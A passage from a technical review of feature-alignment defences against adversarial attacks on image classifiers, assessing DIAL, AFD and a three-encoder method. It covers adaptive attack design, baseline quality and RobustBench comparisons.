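Wang and colleagues also use their domain discriminator as a detector. It correctly identified 99.86% of attacked images and 100% of clean ones. They send images it classifies as clean to an undefended network and the rest to the robust one. This raises clean accuracy from 83.52% to 96.20%, the same as for the undefended network, while accuracy under attack falls only from 57.97% to 57.88%. We would expect a loss of about this size, because the undefended network misclassifies the 0.14% of attacked images that the detector misses.

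These figures assume an attacker who does not know about the detector. The attacked images came from running PGD on the classifier, without optimising them to look clean to the detector. An attacker who knows the whole system could instead search for an image that passes the detector and fools the undefended network. The undefended network has 0% accuracy under PGD, so the detector is the only real obstacle. If this attack worked on a representative half of all images, robust accuracy would fall to about 29%. Wang and colleagues report no attack on the detector and classifier together.

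Such an attack needs a suitable loss. Let $m(x')$ be the highest wrong logit of the undefended network minus its correct logit, and let $d(x')$ be the detector's score for "clean", positive if the image passes. Adding the two is tempting but unreliable. With $m = 6$ and $d = -2$, the sum is 4 and the detector catches the image. With $m = 1$ and $d = 1$, the sum is only 2 but the attack succeeds. Maximising

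$$\min\{\,m(x'),\ d(x')\,\}$$

avoids this problem, because the minimum is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack, and they found that many evaluations used losses that were not.

An even simpler test would be to attack the undefended network with a budget of 1/255 or 2/255 and count how many of the images that fool it also pass the detector. The detector's training attacks had budgets between 8/255 and 12/255. Ordinary networks often fail under much smaller changes, which may leave too faint a trace to detect.

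Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detection methods from seven papers and broke all ten by choosing a suitable loss for each. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know which detector was in use. The properties that researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out not to be. A high detection rate on ordinary PGD images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who is trying to avoid it.

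### What a test of feature alignment should include

AFD, DIAL and CADA discard their discriminators after training, so an attacker only has to target the extractor and classifier. The attack must include every component that processes the image at test time, and use it in the same way as the defence does. For ARN this includes the pre-processor, and for AR-AT the batch normalisation layers for attacked images.

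These defences claim that an attack can't move the features far enough to matter, and a tester can attack that claim directly. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a feature-matching attack, which they used mainly against detectors. The attacker picks a clean image $x^*$ from another class, such as a dog, and looks for a change to the cat image that minimises

$$\|F(x') - F(x^*)\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

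This loss does not use the logits, so an overconfident classifier cannot flatten it. The attack can still fail if the extractor's gradients are uninformative. The choice of $x^*$ also matters, so the attacker should try several images from each wrong class. Moving closer to the features of a dog doesn't guarantee that the classifier will predict "dog", so a sensible attack would finish with some steps that maximise the difference between the logits.

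The same images can test whether the features are invariant. A researcher can freeze the extractor and train a new discriminator on its features to tell clean images from those produced by AutoAttack and the feature-matching attack. If the discriminator separates them easily, the features are at best invariant to PGD.

A fair test also needs a baseline. Popovic and colleagues compared each noisy network with a noise-free network of the same architecture, using attacks suited to each. The equivalent for a feature-alignment defence is to retrain the network with only the alignment term removed, then run every attack on both networks, whereas DIAL's ablation used only PGD.

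## How well the defences perform

Robust accuracy depends on network size and the training recipe as well as the defence, so the fairest comparisons are between networks that one team trained and attacked in the same way. In such comparisons, DIAL's KL form beats TRADES by about one percentage point, and AFD is about as robust as adversarial training. Some papers report much larger gains for this family of methods, but mostly over weaker baselines taken from other papers.

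Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack with the usual $L_\infty$ budget for each dataset. Most of the networks are ResNet-18, the closely related PreAct ResNet-18, or WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, ten times the basic width, and about four times as many weights as the other two.

### DIAL

Levi and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and PreAct ResNet-18 for the other two datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

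| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | DIAL, KL form | DIAL, CE form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.10% / 51.52% | 84.92% / 53.08% | 85.25% / 53.75% | 89.59% / 49.85% |
| SVHN | 89.90% / 45.25% | 90.35% / 49.50% | 90.66% / 51.00% | 92.88% / 46.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.73% / 24.12% | 58.24% / 24.92% | 58.47% / 25.87% | 60.77% / 23.51% |

The KL form of DIAL is more robust than TRADES on all three datasets, by 0.67, 1.50 and 0.95 points, and slightly more accurate on clean images. Adding adversarial weight perturbation to both methods raises their scores on CIFAR-10 but leaves a similar gap, with DIAL at 85.91% clean and 56.78% robust accuracy and TRADES at 85.36% and 56.17%.

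These gains are larger than the variation between training runs, but the choice of test images also introduces error. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 54% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Much of this error cancels when two networks are tested on the same images, but a gain of 0.67 points on a single dataset would still be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because there is a gain on all three datasets.

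Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 comparison is that Levi and colleagues may have reused published TRADES networks or scores. Their baseline with weight perturbation also matches, to two decimal places, an entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. There is no sign of reuse in the SVHN and CIFAR-100 comparisons, where DIAL's gains are a little larger.

The defences rank differently under PGD than under AutoAttack. MART, a method related to TRADES that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies, scored 58.12% under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 58.43% of DIAL's KL form. Under AutoAttack, MART scored 51.10%, 2.65 points below DIAL and also below plain adversarial training.

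On CIFAR-10, DIAL's CE form is 4.49 points more accurate than adversarial training on clean images but 1.67 points less accurate under attack. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, but on SVHN the CE form is more accurate than adversarial training on both measures. TRADES is more robust than the CE form on all three datasets.

Which network gets more images right depends on how many of them an attacker has altered. If that share is $q$, overall accuracy is

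$$(1-q)\cdot\text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot\text{robust accuracy}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the CE form beats adversarial training when $q$ is below 73%, TRADES when it is below 59%, and DIAL's KL form when it is below 53%. But if fewer than about 10% of images are attacked, an undefended network with 95.43% clean accuracy and no robustness does better than the CE form. This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption for a system where one successful attack does serious harm.

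Levi and colleagues suggest combining the two accuracies in a single score, which they call $F_1$-robust. With $r$ for robust accuracy and $c$ for clean accuracy, it is

$$\frac{r}{r + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-r) + (1-c)\right]}.$$

The reported scores use PGD and are nearly equal for the CE form (0.660) and TRADES (0.659). When the same formula is applied to the reported AutoAttack results, the KL form scores highest at 0.638, followed by TRADES at 0.631 and the CE form at 0.622.

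### AFD

Bashivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on every dataset. The table shows results for the Wasserstein version of AFD, and each cell again lists clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The attack budget for Tiny-ImageNet was 0.015.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | AFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35% / 89.99% | 99.14% / 88.66% | 99.14% / 90.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.92% / 36.14% | 81.94% / 43.48% | 85.95% / 37.33% |
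| CIFAR-100 | 56.49% / 18.30% | 60.32% / 21.10% | 58.87% / 18.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.80% / 9.48% | 37.70% / 12.57% | 47.70% / 9.45% |

AFD's robust accuracy is close to that of adversarial training throughout. Its largest lead is 1.19 points, on CIFAR-10, and the paper does not report how much that score varies over repeated runs. TRADES has robust accuracy three to six points higher than AFD on the three harder datasets. AFD has better clean accuracy than adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, by 2.4 and 3.9 points. Its clean accuracy is also ten points higher than that of TRADES on Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 TRADES has higher clean and robust accuracy than AFD.

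All three of these CIFAR-10 networks are weak for their size. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES to 48.54% robust accuracy, five points higher than the TRADES network in the AFD paper, with almost the same clean accuracy. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without additional images has 85.71% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy, which matches AFD on clean images and beats it by 15 points on robustness. A better training recipe might have raised AFD's score too, but these results don't show whether AFD would have kept its small lead over adversarial training.

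The AFD paper also lists scores copied from earlier papers, some with misleading labels. It reports 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD for a TRADES network that it calls a ResNet-18. RobustBench lists the published TRADES network, with the same clean accuracy, as a WideResNet-34-10. Bashivan and colleagues' own TRADES network was much smaller than that, so a reader who trusted the label would wrongly think they had failed to reproduce TRADES.

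### Baselines taken from other papers

Copied baseline results matter more for the three-encoder method. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 83.52% clean accuracy and 53.64% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over five runs. Their TRADES baseline has 83.50% clean accuracy and 52.70% robust accuracy. The 0.94-point gain in robust accuracy is about four times the standard deviation, which would be convincing if the two networks had been trained and tested under the same conditions.

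Some rows of the table seem to combine scores from different networks. The TRADES row shows 50.90% under C&W and 52.70% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should normally be the harder test. The MART row also shows a higher score under AutoAttack than under C&W. For adversarial training, the AutoAttack score of 44.04% matches the one RobustBench gives for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but that network's clean accuracy is 87.14%, while the table lists 86.19%.

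The three-encoder method's advantage in robustness depends heavily on the baseline. The method is 9.6 points more robust than the 44.04% network, but only 2.1 points more robust than the adversarially trained network in the DIAL paper. Compared with the published TRADES network, it is 0.56 points more robust and 1.4 points less accurate on clean images.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report 56.64% clean and 27.93% robust accuracy, compared with 60.32% and 21.10% for TRADES. But their results for the undefended network, adversarial training, TRADES and AFD match those in the AFD paper to two decimal places, and that paper used ResNet-18s. Wang and colleagues don't name their own architecture, but its path from extractor to classifier has three groups of five residual blocks and ends in 640 channels, like a WideResNet-34-10. The 6.8-point gain in robust accuracy therefore seems to come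 partly from using a network about four times as large.

Even the smaller network size can give a much stronger baseline. In the DIAL paper, TRADES reaches 24.92% robust accuracy with a PreAct ResNet-18. Against that baseline, the gain falls to three points before adjusting for network size.

The most useful row in that table is LBGAT, which trains a robust network with guidance from an undefended one. It has 60.64% clean and 29.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, and RobustBench lists the same scores for a WideResNet-34-10. LBGAT beats the three-encoder method by four points in clean accuracy and 1.4 points in robust accuracy. Under PGD, however, the three-encoder method scored higher, at 31.78% compared with 30.56% for LBGAT.

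On Tiny-ImageNet, the reported robust accuracy is 20.64%, compared with 12.57% for TRADES. This looks like a gain of more than 60% in relative terms, but the TRADES score is again from the AFD paper and the conditions were different in several ways:

- Bashivan and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, while Wang and colleagues describe them as 64 × 64. An undefended network had 58.30% clean accuracy in the first paper and 64.62% in the second.
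- AFD's training budget was 0.016, or about 4/255. The three-encoder method trained with budgets between 8/255 and 12/255.
- AFD's test budget was 0.015. Wang and colleagues don't state theirs.

Without the test budget, we can't tell which method the comparison favours. If Wang and colleagues tested at 8/255, their network faced an attack twice as large as the one on TRADES, and its true lead is larger than the reported one. If they used a smaller budget, the higher resolution and larger network could account for much of the lead. The results under the $L_2$ C&W attack suggest that the attack settings differed too. In every defended row from the AFD paper, accuracy under C&W is at most about half the accuracy under PGD, but the three-encoder network's accuracy is higher under C&W (28.29%) than under PGD (24.78%).

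In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also compared nearest-neighbour classifiers with ordinary ones, and this experiment gives a better idea of the gain. On Tiny-ImageNet under PGD, ordinary adversarial training scored 19.6% and the three-encoder method scored 24.6%. The gap is five points, compared with 12 in the main table, where adversarial training scored only 12.62%. The closest rival in this experiment, a metric-learning defence, was 3.9 points behind the three-encoder method. These baselines may also be copied, so five points is still a rough estimate.

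Wang and colleagues tested their network on SVHN with PGD but not AutoAttack. It had 91.01% clean accuracy and 55.20% accuracy under PGD, compared with 91.16% and 50.90% for their TRADES baseline. In the DIAL paper, a smaller TRADES network had 90.35% clean accuracy and 57.10% under 20-step PGD. Unless the two PGD attacks were very different, a well-trained TRADES network would be at least as accurate under PGD as Wang and colleagues' network.

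They also tested three larger architectures on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized pictures. This comparison is better matched because all methods used the same batch size within each architecture. Under PGD, the three-encoder method led the best baseline by 7.3, 5.6 and 0.6 points. However, some baselines had clearly trained badly. On one architecture, MART had a clean accuracy of 28.31%, while adversarial training had 80.71%. The larger gains remain uncertain because there are no AutoAttack scores.

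The robust accuracy of weak and strong baselines can differ by more than any gain from aligning features. For example, plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network reaches 18.30% in the AFD paper, 18.95% in a 2020 RobustBench entry, and 24.12% in the DIAL paper.

### The leaders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network, a WideResNet-94-16, is about eight times as large as a WideResNet-34-10 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The top network for CIFAR-100 was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, which reached 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy.

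DIAL, AFD and the three-encoder method are not on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. If we inserted their published scores one at a time among its 99 entries, DIAL with weight perturbation would rank 53rd, DIAL's KL form 62nd, the three-encoder method 63rd and AFD 88th. A fairer comparison for DIAL is with networks of the same size trained without additional images. The best such WideResNet-34-10 has 85.32% clean accuracy and 58.04% robust accuracy, and its robust accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points higher than that of DIAL with weight perturbation.

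Comparing pairs of RobustBench entries gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributes. The table also includes DIAL's discriminator for comparison. All results are for CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy listed first.

| Change | Before | After | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network (PreAct ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16), both with 100 million synthetic images | 87.35% / 58.50% | 88.74% / 66.10% | 7.60 |
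| 20 million synthetic images, same loss | 85.31% / 57.09% | 92.16% / 67.73% | 10.64 |
| Redesigned architecture, both with 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% / 70.69% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 0.38 |
| New loss, both with 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% / 67.31% | 92.16% / 67.73% | 0.42 |
| DIAL's KL form instead of TRADES | 84.92% / 53.08% | 85.25% / 53.75% | 0.67 |

The networks in each pair may differ in more than the change being tested. In the second row, the network trained with synthetic images is a WideResNet-28-10, slightly smaller than the WideResNet-34-10 it is compared with, so the data may have helped even more than the table shows. Several other rows compare results from different papers, whose training recipes may differ. Still, data and network size each add many times as much as any other change.

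The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on 100 million of them in 2021 reached 63.38% robust accuracy, while a 2023 network of the same size reached 67.31% with 20 million. The 2023 paper's title attributes the improvement to better diffusion models, the generators that produced the images.

DIAL's gain looks better beside those from the new loss and the redesigned architecture, which are about the same size. Its discriminator also adds no computation at test time. But the other two gains came on top of large synthetic datasets, where improvement may be harder. Levi, Bashivan, Wang and their colleagues all trained without synthetic images, so their results don't show whether feature alignment would still help with the extra data, which might already provide the same benefit.

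### Feature methods on the leaderboards

None of the top ten entries on either leaderboard uses a domain discriminator or trains separate robust and non-robust outputs. The CIFAR-10 entry most similar to feature alignment is the metric-learning defence from 2019, which constrains the distance between the features of clean and attacked images. It ranks 77th, with 86.21% clean and 47.41% robust accuracy.

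MeanSparse, one of the methods near the top, changes the features without aligning or splitting them. It removes small variations of each feature around its mean in a network that has already been trained. When its developers added it to the current CIFAR-10 leader, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But according to RobustBench, an attack that used BPDA to get around the added step reduced accuracy to 73.10%, lower than the network had without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 42.67% to 44.78% under AutoAttack, then fell to 42.25% under the adapted attack. Gains of one or two points from changing the features should therefore be tested with an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack.

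Learning from another network has a better record. On RobustBench, LBGAT with weight perturbation has 62.99% clean and 31.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. The network from the paper that introduced weight perturbation has 60.38% and 28.86% with the same architecture. The 2.3-point difference in robust accuracy is larger than any of DIAL's gains over TRADES, although the two networks come from different papers and their training may differ in other ways. LBGAT helps less with robustness on CIFAR-10, where its RobustBench results are 88.22% clean and 52.86% robust accuracy, 3.3 points better than TRADES on clean images and 0.2 points worse under attack.

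Other RobustBench entries combine two complete networks, one accurate and one robust. Like the splitting methods, they aim to keep the clean accuracy that robust training usually loses. The best of these ensembles on CIFAR-100 has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Its robust score comes from an adaptive version of AutoAttack, whereas Wang and colleagues tested their combination of two classifiers only with PGD images generated without taking the detector into account.

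### ImageNet and recent results

Researchers usually test ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR budget, so the scores are not comparable with those above. The best networks had just under 60% robust accuracy in mid-2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) links the strong ImageNet results to larger models, in particular the vision transformer Swin-L and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. It links the CIFAR-10 records to 50 million additional images.

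*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that these two networks were trained with ordinary three-step PGD for 300 epochs, with strong data augmentation and no feature alignment. The study also examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks in February 2025. Seven of them were these two networks, their smaller versions, or models built on them.

Recent papers on feature alignment report gains that are small or mostly in clean accuracy. AR-AT (2024) outperformed TRADES mainly on clean images, and TAROT (2025) gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy on Office-Home and none on VisDA2017.

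The newest entries on both CIFAR leaderboards date from 2024, so the lists may be missing later progress. A new alignment method would have to be tested on top of the leading entries' recipe to show that it improves their results. This would take a lot of compute at full size, but a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images already reaches 67.31% robust accuracy and would be a much stronger baseline than those in the DIAL, AFD and three-encoder papers.
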